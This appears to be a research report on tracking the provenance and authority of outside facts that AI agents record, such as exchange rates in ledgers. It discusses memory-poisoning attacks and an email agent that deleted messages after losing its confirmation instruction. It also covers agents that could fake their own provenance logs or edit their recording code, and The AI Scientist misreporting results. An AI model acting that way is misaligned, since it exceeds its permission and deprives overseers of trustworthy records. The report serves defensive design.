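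The register would have to name a specific field as well as a system. The customer's false claim about the service credit was in Zendesk, the company's real support system, so an agent told to trust Zendesk could still have believed it. To settle whether a credit exists, the register should point to a field where staff record their decision and which customers can't edit.

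## How warnings about a source are lost before the record is written

Suppose the agent booking the Lyon invoice searches for the transaction-date rate and finds only a forum post. It notes, "a forum post gives the rate as 1.10, unconfirmed". By the time the figure reaches the ledger, that note may have become "rate: 1.10". If 1.10 happens to be the correct rate, a check against the true figure would pass, but the ledger still wouldn't show that the figure came from an unreliable source.

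### From a forum post to a database field

The warning can disappear gradually, with no single step looking like a serious mistake:

| Step | What the step produces | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A forum post gives the rate as 1.10, unconfirmed | Nothing yet |
| Summary | One source reports a rate of 1.10 | The forum, and the word "unconfirmed" |
| Stored memory | The rate for the Lyon invoice is 1.10 | The fact that someone merely reported it |
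| Database field | rate: 1.10 | Any room for a warning |

Developers tune memory systems to store less text, respond faster and retrieve answers more accurately. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) points out that all these goals encourage dropping words that aren't needed to answer a question, such as "unconfirmed" when the question is "what was the rate?" The paper cites a study by Kwon in which the loss was worst for conversational hearsay, where warnings matter most. In that study, 55% of the memory entries drawn from hearsay no longer showed how well established the claim was, compared with 7% of those drawn from business email.

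Models also drop hedges when they summarise hospital notes. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had three models summarise or simplify 1,200 clinical documents containing phrases such as "possible pneumonia". The models kept the original degree of certainty for only 34% to 46% of the findings they retained, and stated 38% to 45% as definite. Instructing the models to preserve hedges raised the share with the original certainty to 63% at best. About a third of the phrases were plain negatives such as "no pneumonia", so these figures don't measure hedges alone. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it answered correctly 78% of the time, which suggests that models often drop hedges they can interpret correctly.

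Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how often ordinary components lost an explicit "unverified" label. Summarisers lost its meaning in 10% to 13% of 60 outputs. Five small open models compressed notes for memory and, across 250 notes, lost it in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. If losses at the two steps were independent, between 9% and 58% of labels would survive both.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested larger models with pairs of conversations that contained the same claim. In one conversation the user stated the claim, and in the other it came from a source with no authority for the intended use. The researchers combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models, and 48 of the 49 combinations sometimes stored the unauthorised claim as if it had the same authority as the user's. The remaining combination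 stored no unauthorised claims. On average, the models left out 74% of the unauthorised claims, but they stored about two-thirds of the rest as if they had the user's authority.

A warning preserved through every earlier step can still be lost when the value is written to a database field. A numeric column, for example, accepts 1.10 but rejects "1.10, unconfirmed". *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the next component often accepts only one answer, and that a structured field can hide doubt about whether the value is right.

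Instructions can disappear the same way warnings do. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) cites a press report about an email agent whose owner had told it to confirm before acting. The agent lost that instruction when software compressed its context, and deleted over two hundred messages it was only supposed to review.

### Whether a trusted tool adds justification

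Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that many agent programs treat claims as better justified than they are. They define semantic laundering as what happens when a weakly justified claim enters a tool or other interface and comes out with the status of a well-justified one, although nothing in between added justification. On their account, moving text from one program to another doesn't add justification. Adding it requires either a new observation or a new rule of inference that someone has independently established as correct, such as a mathematical derivation.

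The main example is a tool that consists of another language model. Suppose the agent sends the forum's rate of 1.10 to a "rate checker", which prompts a second model to judge whether the rate is plausible. The model outputs "yes", and the software logs the answer as a tool result, just as it would log the result of a database query. The log appears to show that a tool confirmed the rate, although nothing has compared it with any published or traded rate.

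Romanchuk and Bondar turn this into what they call the theorem of inevitable self-licensing. It rests on three assumptions about the agent's software:

- It treats statements from the agent and from its tools as interchangeable.
- It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
- It lets statements written by models influence how much status a claim receives.

Under these assumptions, one model's statement can promote another's, and the software cannot rule out circular justification. A stronger second model doesn't solve the problem because it still produces statements instead of observations. The theorem is fairly modest despite its name, since its assumptions contain most of the conclusion and it applies only to software built this way.

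Romanchuk and Bondar accept that some tools add justification, because they check or measure something. A connection to the European Central Bank's published rates brings in new evidence, and a program that converts dollars per euro into euros per dollar applies sound arithmetic. They divide tools into observers, computations and generators, and say that only generators, such as language models, produce output that can never count as an observation. Their objection is to software that treats all three alike.

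These classes are still too coarse for official records, because whether a tool counts as an observer depends on the claim. A search tool observes that a forum post contains the figure 1.10, but it doesn't observe the exchange rate. Romanchuk and Bondar count database queries as observers, but in the benchmark by Sadon and colleagues, a query to the support system could accurately return a customer's false claim that the company had approved a credit.

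Romanchuk and Bondar are arguably too strict about second models, because they assume that a component's quality never counts as justification. A second model that rereads the original page and catches a wrong digit has used evidence, and a low measured error rate is some reason to trust its reading. But a less strict view still wouldn't justify the forum's rate, since even a perfect reading would establish only what the post says.

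### Keeping the origin outside the text

Several 2026 papers propose storing a fact's origin separately from its wording. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways in which a fact can shed an untrusted origin: the agent paraphrases it, a trusted tool repeats it, or several planted copies seem to confirm it. Applied to the invoice, the repair would work like this:

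1. When the rate arrives, software records its origin from the channel that delivered it, such as an authenticated connection to a named system or an open web page. A forum post that calls its rate "official" still has the origin "web page".
2. The software stores the origin in a separate field that the model can't edit. Provenance standards offer formats for this.
3. Everything the agent derives from the post inherits its origin. Paraphrase and repetition never raise its authority.
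4. Only a separately recorded event can raise it, for example when an authorised person approves this rate for this invoice.
5. Before the agent writes to the ledger, ordinary code compares the rate's authority with the level that the field requires.

In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) propose a design in which even a trusted tool passes on the low authority of the outside data it reads. The company's own search program could therefore deliver the forum post reliably without making it more authoritative.

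Romanchuk and Bondar insist that the channel a claim travels through doesn't justify it. This is compatible with assigning authority by channel, because the channel sets only an upper limit on the claim's authority. An authenticated connection can show that a figure came from the European Central Bank, but the agent might still have requested the figure for the wrong day.

Companies would have to adapt these designs for outside facts, since most of the designs rank the user's own statements near the top. The policy that Zhan and colleagues use treats a direct statement from the user as authorised and everything from a tool as unendorsed. That works for a user's home address, but an exchange rate from the governing source should rank above an employee's recollection, even though a tool delivers it. The company's source register would therefore have to set the levels for each field.

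### The weakest-support rule

A dollar amount in the ledger depends on both the invoice and the exchange rate, so the software needs a rule for combining their authority. In the version given by Xu and colleagues, a derived claim can have no more authority than the least authoritative source supporting it:

authority of claim ≤ minimum authority of its supports

Suppose the company uses three levels. At level 1 the agent may quote a figure, at level 2 it may propose the figure for approval, and at level 3 it may enter the figure automatically. The €250,000 comes from an authenticated invoice at level 3, and the rate of 1.10 comes from the forum at level 1. Multiplying them gives $275,000, and the authority of that amount is min(3, 1) = 1, so the agent may quote it but can't book it. This is the right result because the dollar amount depends on the forum post.

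Now suppose the agent also retrieves 1.10 from the company's governing source, at level 3, and that this source didn't take its figure from the forum. The minimum over everything is still 1. But it would be absurd to block the entry, since anyone could then stop the company from booking a correct rate by posting the same rate on a forum. The post is no longer a necessary support, because the dollar amount would stand without it. The software should therefore take the minimum within each chain of evidence and then use the strongest chain:

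authority = max(min(3, 1), min(3, 3)) = max(1, 3) = 3

Under this formula, repeating a claim doesn't raise its authority. A hundred forum posts make a hundred chains at level 1, so the highest level is still 1. The strong chain must also be independent of the forum. If a colleague had copied 1.10 from the post into the company's approved rate table, that chain would include the post and its authority would also be 1.

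Existing designs are stricter in some cases. Louck's requires two independent trusted sources or fresh approval from the user if an untrusted item suggests the value for an action. A forum post that gives the same rate as the governing source could therefore block a rate which that source alone would have justified. This rule makes sense for a payment to an unfamiliar account but seems excessive for a published exchange rate. For a tax rate, accepting two agreeing sources would be too lenient, because only the statute determines the rate.

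Software can apply the rule only if it knows which supports were necessary, which is hard to determine when a model has read several documents at once. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem. For now, software has to assume that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes this assumption as sound but possibly too conservative. It mentions an alternative by Siddiqui and colleagues, who identify the messages that influenced an answer and regenerate the answer from those alone. For a published exchange rate, code can avoid the problem by copying the figure directly from the governing source's data.

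### Measured benefits and costs

Zhan and colleagues tested how the form of a label affects what agents do. They gave seven models a stored claim and a task that depended on it. In half the cases the claim's source authorised the action, and in the other half it didn't:

| What the model received | Unauthorised actions taken | Authorised actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| The claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
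| The claim with its source named in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a general warning about unreliable memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim labelled with the lowest authority in the whole conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim with a correct, separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with both a correct label and its source in the text | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The general warning made the models refuse legitimate and unauthorised actions about equally often. Taking the minimum over the whole conversation had the same effect and blocked nearly all legitimate work. Only the correct separate labels stopped most unauthorised actions without blocking legitimate ones at a similar rate.

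In a complete system, where a model assigned the labels itself, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% without labels to zero with them. The success rate on authorised tasks hardly changed, at 39.7% without labels and 40.0% with them. Both rates were low partly because the memory had omitted many authorised claims, which labels cannot restore.

Showing the model a label is less dependable than enforcing the label in code. GPT-5.4 mini took 33.1% of the unauthorised actions when a claim was correctly labelled but its text named no source. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that agents followed confident phrasing regardless of source and ignored passive tags. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared labelling low-authority claims with withholding them whenever a request needed more authority. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 19.6% of the time with labels and 6.2% with withholding.

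Enforcement can also discard too much. In Louck's tests on eight models, attacks that disguised a claim's origin succeeded 68% of the time, both with no defence and with software that scored how trustworthy the text looked. Binding the origin to the claim cut this to zero and still allowed every legitimate action that independent sources supported. In a related test, the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77% when independent sources could no longer raise a claim's authority.

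Much more was lost when Li and colleagues tested a version of Louck's design that withheld everything derived from outside content. With GPT-5.6-terra, the agent could recall only 9.6% of what users had explicitly asked it to remember, because most of it had arrived alongside outside material. *SAFE-Mem* labels individual claims and limits what each may be used for. The agent can use a forum post to answer "what did the forum say?" but not "which rate do we use?" This cut successful attacks from 26.7% to 2.6% and raised recall from 75.9% to 86.3%. It doesn't catch ordinary false facts, so a wrong rate from the governing source would pass.

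Xu and colleagues' gate depends on correct labels. When the labels were intact, it let no unauthorised high-risk action through, which its design nearly guarantees. When 20% of the provenance was missing, the gate remained safe, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81.4%. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

Structured memory fields aren't enough either if a model fills them in. Cerruti and colleagues tested how agents handled changing permissions in procurement, cybersecurity and finance, with no attacker involved. In one case, an approver had allowed purchases of lunches only, but the purchasing system's category for the supplier also covered reception refreshments, and the agent's memory listed the wider category as permitted. When models updated their memory piece by piece, agents carried out 27.7% of unauthorised requests with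 structured records and 14.9% with free text. When models wrote the memory all at once from the full history, the rates were 0.8% and 1.3%.

Rebuilding the structured memory from the full history after every three blocks of new material cut the rate to 4.3%, but used up to three times as many input tokens. The benefit could also fade quickly. In one small procurement test, the rate was 2.5% when the last step was a rebuild and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it. An agent booking an invoice should therefore fetch the rate it applies from the governing source again instead of relying on its memory. Software can then store the origin of that rate with the entry, which would also help the company find the entries that depend on it if it later proves wrong.

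## Standards for recording where a value came from

Software that stores a rate's origin beside the ledger entry needs a format that other programs can read, including those an auditor might use in ten years. The most general such format is PROV, a family of specifications from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its data model, which applies to anything from a ledger entry to a painting.

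### The PROV model

PROV describes three types of thing. An entity is something with fixed aspects, such as a web page, a rate or a ledger entry. An activity, such as a lookup, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software. PROV's "agent" is much broader than "AI agent", since it includes the bank that published a rate and the accountant who needed it.

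Relations connect these things. For the Lyon invoice, the main ones would be:

| Relation | Name in PROV | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | used | The lookup read a central bank's rate table |
| Generation | wasGeneratedBy | The lookup produced the rate of 1.10 |
| Derivation | wasDerivedFrom | The rate came from the table |
| Attribution | wasAttributedTo | The table came from the central bank |
| Association | wasAssociatedWith | The AI agent carried out the lookup |
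| Delegation | actedOnBehalfOf | The AI agent booked the invoice for an accountant |

Use and derivation are easy to confuse. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it. The painter used that paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. An AI agent that opens three pages of exchange rates has likewise used all three, though the figure it writes may come from only one. PROV can record which one, but each application has to determine that itself.

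Primary source is a special case of derivation. Moreau and Missier define a primary source as something produced by someone with direct knowledge of the topic at the time. They made primary source a relation because the same document can be primary for one thing and not for another. For example, a central bank's table is a primary source for the bank's own reference rate, but not for the price at which a commercial bank sold the company its euros. Moreau and Missier accept that people can disagree about what counts as primary, and refer them to the conventions of their field.

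### A PROV record for the Lyon invoice

Suppose the supplier dated the invoice 3 November 2026, and the AI agent books it two days later for an accountant named Maya Brandt. Here is a possible record in PROV's text notation, with invented values and without the prefix declarations.

```
entity(ex:invoice, [ ex:amount="250000", ex:currency="EUR" ])
entity(ex:rateTable, [ ex:sha256="7c1e...b04d" ])
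entity(ex:rate, [ ex:value="1.10", ex:unit="USD per EUR",
                  ex:rateDate="2026-11-03" ])
entity(ex:ledgerEntry, [ ex:amount="275000", ex:currency="USD" ])

agent(ex:centralBank, [ prov:type='prov:Organization' ])
agent(ex:invoiceBot, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
agent(ex:mayaBrandt, [ prov:type='prov:Person' ])

activity(ex:lookup)
activity(ex:booking)

wasAttributedTo(ex:rateTable, ex:centralBank)
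used(ex:lookup, ex:rateTable, 2026-11-05T09:12:04Z)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:rate, ex:lookup, 2026-11-05T09:12:05Z)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:rate, ex:rateTable,
               [ prov:type='prov:PrimarySource' ])

used(ex:booking, ex:invoice)
used(ex:booking, ex:rate)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:ledgerEntry, ex:booking, 2026-11-05T09:12:09Z)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:ledgerEntry, ex:invoice)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:ledgerEntry, ex:rate)

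wasAssociatedWith(ex:lookup, ex:invoiceBot)
wasAssociatedWith(ex:booking, ex:invoiceBot)
actedOnBehalfOf(ex:invoiceBot, ex:mayaBrandt, ex:booking)
```

An auditor can follow the derivations back from the $275,000 to the invoice and the rate, then to the table and the bank. The long code labelled "sha256" is a hash, a value computed from the response that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the company kept a copy of the response, the auditor can recompute the hash and compare it with the recorded one.

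The record has two dates because the agent retrieved the table on 5 November but needed the rate for 3 November. PROV has a standard place for the retrieval date but not for the date of the rate. The company had to invent "rateDate", along with the attributes for the unit and the hash, which is why they carry the prefix "ex" instead of "prov". Another company could also follow PROV but call the same attribute "valueDate", and software that reads both records wouldn't match the two.

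The last line identifies the person the agent acted for. In PROV, delegation assigns authority and responsibility to the delegate, while the person who delegated keeps some responsibility for the outcome, though PROV doesn't specify how much. The line doesn't prove that Brandt delegated anything, since any program that can write the record can write that line. PROV partly addresses this with the bundle, a named set of statements that has its own provenance, so that a reader can see who wrote the record and when.

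### What other standards add

PROV has been a W3C Recommendation, the consortium's term for a finished standard, since April 2013. *The PROV-JSONLD Serialization* (Moreau and Huynh, 2024) proposes a way of writing PROV records in a format that web software commonly uses, but it is a submission from W3C members, not a Recommendation. CDIF, a framework for exchanging research data between fields, has adopted PROV's definition of provenance. Current research agents do not implement PROV, according to *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026).

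PROV-AGENT (Souza and colleagues, 2025) extends the provenance model to cover an AI agent's prompts and decisions. For the invoice, it could record the prompt that contained the rate table and the AI model that read it. Other groups have proposed their own schemes, and a survey cited in *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found no shared scheme for what an agent's run should record. A company that uses agents from two vendors will therefore probably have to translate between their logs.

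OpenLineage is an open standard for data pipelines, the scheduled programs that move and transform data. Each time a job runs, it emits an event that lists the job, the run, and the datasets it read and wrote. Optional fields can show which input columns fed which output columns. A company could use these events to find every report that depends on its exchange-rate table. The events wouldn't normally show which web page supplied the rate for one invoice, because OpenLineage describes datasets and columns, not single rows.

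*Data Provenance Standards* (2023), from the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, also describes whole datasets. It proposed eight standards, covering source, legal rights, privacy, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and lineage. Intended use is a valuable addition because PROV has no field for it. The European Central Bank's warning against using its reference rates for transactions could go there, where software could find it.

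The standards body OASIS took over this work. It announced a committee to build on version 1.0.0 of the standards (OASIS, 2025), with the aim of tagging data down to the level of databases, tables and columns (OASIS, *Call for Participation*). The committee's first draft, dated 7 May 2026, passed with six votes, one more than it needed (OASIS, 2026), and was open for public review until 12 June (OASIS, *Invitation to comment*, 2026). There is still little evidence of use. IBM tested the Alliance's standards in its process for clearing data for use, but IBM also helped create them.

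The most widely adopted of these standards covers media files. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes Content Credentials, which attach a signed manifest to an image, video, audio recording or document. A manifest consists of assertions about the file, a claim that connects them to the signer, and a digital signature over the whole (C2PA, 2025). Every manifest must list the actions performed, such as "created" or "edited", and must contain a cryptographic link to the file, so any later change to the file invalidates the manifest. It can also point to earlier files used to make the current one and to the prompt given to an AI image generator.

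C2PA (2026) reported in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials. The latest version it described, 2.3, is dated 5 January 2026 in C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026). C2PA also says that TikTok joined its steering committee in July. This adoption centres on photos and videos. A central bank could sign a PDF of its rates in the same way, but the manifest would belong to the file, and an agent that copied one number into a ledger would not copy the manifest with it. The agent's own provenance record would have to point back to the signed file.

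### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash and combines it with a private key that only the publisher should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can then check the signature. A valid one shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. Everything else about the file needs other evidence:

| Question about a signed rate table | What answers it |
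|---|---|
| Has anyone changed it since it was signed? | The signature |
| Who signed it? | The signature, plus a certificate that ties the key to a name |
| Did it exist by 5 November? | A time stamp from a trusted service |
| Is 1.10 the correct rate? | Other evidence about the market |
| Did the agent copy the right row? | A comparison of the entry with the table |
| Should the company use this table? | The company's source register |

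A signature reliably identifies the publisher only if the publisher kept its key secret and the certificate issuer checked the publisher's identity properly. To address the second condition, C2PA keeps a list of certificate issuers that meet its requirements. C2PA says that Content Credentials show only that the provenance information is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the signer is on a known list. They do not show whether the information is true.

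If the European Central Bank had signed its faulty PDFs from 2018 and 2019, every signature would have been valid, and software set up to trust the bank's key would have treated the wrong rates as more reliable than it did without signatures.

A camera's signature doesn't prove that what a photo shows is real. In September 2026, Apple described Reference Image, an iPhone 18 Pro mode that works outside the C2PA system and signs pixel data at the sensor. Developers soon pointed out that someone could photograph a screen, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). The signature would correctly show that the camera took the picture, even if the screen displayed a fake.

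Most of the figures an AI agent looks up arrive over HTTPS, the encrypted connection that browsers use, rather than in signed files. HTTPS lets the agent's software confirm that it is talking to the central bank's website, but it doesn't give the company proof to show anyone else. Both ends of the connection share the session's secret keys, so the company could have made up the response and encrypted it just as the bank would have. The hash in the PROV record has a similar weakness because the company computed it. It shows only that the saved copy hasn't changed since then.

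Verifiable credentials are one of three main ways to get stronger evidence. A verifiable credential is a signed set of statements about a subject, in a format that W3C has standardised. A tax authority could issue one that confirms the Lyon supplier's VAT number. The agent could then check the signature without contacting the authority, though it would still need to check whether the credential had been revoked. This suits facts about a company or person better than a rate that changes every day. W3C's minutes of 14 April 2026 describe a group working on threat models and on selective disclosure, which lets the holder reveal only part of a credential.

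A publisher can also sign its web responses using HTTP Message Signatures, a method the internet's main standards body published in 2024. The server signs chosen parts of the response with its private key, and the agent's software stores the signature with the response. An auditor could then confirm that the central bank's server sent that table, even if the auditor doesn't trust the company. This works only if the publisher supports it and the signature covers the table itself, not just the response's headers.

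When a publisher doesn't sign its data, a third party can sometimes help prove what the server sent. In systems such as TLSNotary, a notary joins the encrypted connection and holds part of the session's secret keys, so the company can't forge a response by itself. After the company commits to the response it received, the notary signs a statement about it. The publisher doesn't need to change anything, but an auditor has to trust that the notary didn't collude with the company.

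Any of these standards is probably excessive for a routine invoice, because an auditor can usually look up a central bank's historical exchange rate. They would be more useful for pages that change without keeping old versions, such as a supplier's price list.

### Whether the agent should write its own provenance

The PROV record for the invoice is supposed to let people check the AI agent, so it is risky to let the agent write it. The agent knows which task it was doing and can explain why it chose the rate for 3 November, but models are often wrong about what determined their own answers, as Naphade's tests showed. An agent that took the rate from memory could write an equally tidy record naming a central bank's table that it never opened.

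K-Dense BYOK, an open-source research assistant by Brueckner and colleagues, monitors its agent and adds a line to a log for each action the agent takes. Each line records the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files that the action read or wrote, with a hash of each file. The agent does not keep this log itself and has no tool that writes to it.

Watching from outside has its own weakness, since software can see what an agent does without knowing which input mattered. If the agent runs a script, the recorder can only compare the files before and after. Brueckner and colleagues deal with this by labelling each link between an action and a file:

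- *Observed* means that the tool named the file, or that the comparison of files clearly tied the change to that action.
- *Inferred* means that a neighbouring action could have caused the change.
- *Declared* means that only the model asserted the link. The software never upgrades this label.

A company could adapt the labels for outside figures and let an agent make automatic entries only when the link to the source is observed. The software would also have to hash the response as soon as it arrived. K-Dense BYOK sometimes hashes a helper agent's files only when it collects them, and Brueckner and colleagues point out that a later match then shows only that the file hasn't changed since collection.

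The agent can still explain its reasoning in a separate notebook that cites the files the recorder tracks. If someone regenerates a file after the agent cited it, the software flags the citation. This division seems right for official records too. Software would record the source, the times and the hash, and the agent would add a note on why it thought the rate applied. An auditor could use the note to decide what to investigate, but would treat only the software's record as evidence.

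PROV-AGENT records an agent's decisions from inside the agent's own program, using code added to its tools and model calls. This code can capture prompts and model outputs that an outside observer might miss. But if the agent can change its own program, it might be able to change the recording code too. An outside log has the same weakness if it is kept on a computer where the agent can run arbitrary commands, because the agent may not need a special tool to edit the file. Brueckner and colleagues cite a proposal by Nian and colleagues for a separate layer that intercepts every action and keeps a record nobody can alter unnoticed.

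No one has yet tested whether any of this makes records more accurate. On 20 research prompts, K-Dense BYOK scored 64.5% for how well others could regenerate, trace and audit its work, compared with 26.0% for Claude Science running the same model. But K-Dense BYOK's developers designed and ran the comparison, and they scored the files each system delivered, not the provenance log.

### Whether a log of actions is enough

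Even with a complete log of an agent's actions, an auditor may not be able to tell which source a particular entry came from. Suppose an agent opens four pages that all give a tax rate of 20%, including the statute and an accountant's blog, and then writes 20% into a register. The log shows four visits and one entry, but not which page the agent relied on. This will matter when the blog changes its figure while the statute stays the same.

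Rasheed and colleagues argue that each important claim needs its own link to the evidence for it. Their main example is The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers. It reported improved training efficiency in an experiment where computation had risen by 23% and running time by 18%. It seems to have treated higher accuracy as efficiency. The logs recorded which code had run, but not how the system inferred the claim from the results. Independent evaluators spent hours reconstructing what had happened.

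They propose a graph that connects sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims, with each connection marked as supporting, contradicting, refining or being a prerequisite. Four measures then describe how easy the result is to audit. In this invented case file, an agent has written ten values:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Case file |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Claims with a complete path to a source / all claims | 8 of 10, or 80% |
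| Soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim / all citations | 9 of 12, or 75% |
| Contradiction transparency | Reported conflicts between sources / all such conflicts | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim | 6 minutes |

Soundness is close to the citation accuracy that other researchers have measured. Contradiction transparency is more unusual, and it addresses the problem of agents that find two conflicting figures and record one without mentioning the other. It is also the hardest to calculate, because someone first has to find all the conflicts, including those the agent ignored.

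Defenders of plain logs say that logs are easy to collect and inexpensive, while graphs are expensive to maintain. Rasheed and colleagues reply that checking claims by hand afterwards can cost more than generating them, and they cite systems in which graph-based memory reduced costs or improved answers. Those results concern how well agents perform tasks, so they are weak evidence about the cost of an audit trail. Another objection is that better models will make the links in a graph unnecessary. The reply to this objection is stronger, because people need to know which source supports a claim even when the claim is correct.

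A more serious difficulty is that the model may write the graph's reasoning steps itself. The steps would then be its own account of why it reached a conclusion, and would deserve the same suspicion as any other provenance an agent writes about itself. Rasheed and colleagues would have software test whether each source supports its claim. This catches bad citations, but it doesn't show that the model used the source it cites. Their article argues for the design with a worked example and no experiment, so it doesn't show how well such a graph would perform in practice.

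Single values avoid most of this difficulty. The invoice needs one link from the ledger entry to the rate and another from the rate to a row in the central bank's table, and ordinary code can create both as it copies the figure. The objection about storage is also weak here, because a few extra fields per entry take up little space. But a case file's conclusion that a supplier is "financially sound" may rest on a dozen documents and a judgment about how to weigh them, so it probably needs both the fuller graph and a person to read it. The log of actions is worth keeping in either case, since it can show that the agent saw a conflicting figure and left it out.

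### Who supplied a value and whether to follow them

None of these standards would detect the error if an agent booked the invoice at 1.08, the monthly average, when the company's policy required the transaction-date rate. The PROV record would be just as valid, a signature from the publisher would still verify, and coverage and soundness would both be 100%.

In *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem*, Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026) similarly argue that provenance technology for media improves transparency and accountability, but people must still decide what to believe. A company, unlike the viewer of a news video, can decide in advance which sources to trust and record this in its source register.

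PROV can record that decision next to the value. When it associates an agent with an activity, it can also name a plan, meaning the steps the agent was supposed to follow. The company could name the current version of its register there:

```
wasAssociatedWith(ex:lookup, ex:invoiceBot, ex:sourceRegister_v12)
```

Ordinary code could then compare the publisher and date in the PROV record with what version 12 requires, and reject the 1.08 before it reached the ledger. PROV does not make this comparison itself. The register is also an entity, so it can have its own provenance, which might show that the finance director approved version 12 in September. The company's rules determine whether the director was entitled to approve it.

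## How auditors, accountants, drug regulators and courts admit outside figures

A company deciding which outside figures its AI agents may record can borrow from institutions that have already settled similar questions. Auditors decide whether someone else's figure supports a company's accounts, and accountants decide which of several true figures belongs in them. Drug regulators set conditions for trusting a manufacturer's electronic records, and courts decide whether a jury may rely on a number that no witness can vouch for. Most of these rules are older than AI agents, but they apply to the records agents write.

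### Audit evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for auditors of companies listed in the US. Its standard *AS 1105* requires audit evidence to be both relevant and reliable. Last year's tax rate, for example, is irrelevant to this year's return even if it comes from a reliable source. Reliability depends on the source and the circumstances, and evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable.

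Some of the standard's details apply to mistakes that agents make. More evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, whereas a second copy of a table was enough to sway every model in Schuster and colleagues' tests. When two sources conflict, the auditor has to do whatever work is needed to resolve the conflict, while most of those models just picked one source. If a third party attaches a disclaimer to its evidence, the auditor should evaluate how the disclaimer affects reliability. An auditor using the European Central Bank's exchange rates should therefore consider the bank's warning about them in light of the intended use.

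A recent amendment, paragraph .10A, covers electronic information that a company received from outside and gave to its auditor. The auditor has to find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must also test either the information, to see whether the company changed it, or the company's controls over it. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) gives cash receipts, shipping documents and purchase orders as examples. But the wording seems broad enough to cover a rate table that an agent downloaded, which would make the agent part of the process that the auditor has to understand.

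The amendment applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so for most companies with a calendar year it will first apply to the audit of their 2026 accounts. Under the policy statement, the PCAOB will not penalise auditors for skipping the separate tests if they conclude, from the risks and their other work, that there is at most a remote possibility of a change that makes the information unreliable. An auditor could reach that conclusion fairly easily if ordinary code copied the rate and saved the original response. The conclusion would be harder to defend if a language model had retyped the figure, because models sometimes output a made-up value after a failed lookup.

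Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). The British version of the relevant standard, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2020), lists factors for judging an external source. The first is the source's "nature and authority", and the example is a central bank or statistics office with a legislative mandate. Such a body is likely to be an authority "for certain types of information", so its authority depends on the figure. Other factors include the company's ability to influence the source, the source's track record, whether the market accepts it for a similar purpose, and whether other information contradicts it. *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, from Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB), contains the same list.

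The same organisation can have two roles under this standard. A property firm that publishes average prices for a region is an external information source, because the figures suit a broad range of users and any one user will struggle to influence them. If an audited company pays the same firm to value its warehouse, the firm becomes the company's expert, and the auditor has to evaluate its competence, capabilities and objectivity. If an agent records only the firm's name, a reader can't tell from the record which role the firm had.

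Sometimes only one body publishes a figure, such as an official inflation rate, so the auditor has nothing independent to compare it with. If the source is credible and authoritative, the FRC accepts that the auditor may need to do little more than check the figure against the source's website. The auditor may also want to know why management chose the source and how it considered the source's reliability. Management would have no reason to give for the choice if an agent had simply used the first page it found.

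Neither the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the ISAs, nor the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has yet issued specific rules on facts that AI agents look up. The IAASB opened a consultation on a revised ISA 500 on 5 August 2026, according to its *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*. The proposals would update the definition of audit evidence for digital records and strengthen the requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability. The board chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, according to its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). Comments close on 15 December, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standard for the last quarter of 2027. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists planned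 staff guidance on how a company's use of "super intelligence" in financial reporting affects its audit.

### Exchange rates and vendor prices

International accounting standards specify which of several reliable figures to use, which an auditor's reliability test does not. Under IAS 21, the standard on foreign currency, a company first records a foreign transaction at the spot rate on the transaction date. It may use a weekly or monthly average as an approximation, unless rates fluctuate significantly. At the end of a reporting period, it converts any amount still owed at that day's closing rate and normally reports the difference as a gain or loss. US standards, which the company in the Lyon example would probably follow, are similar on these points.

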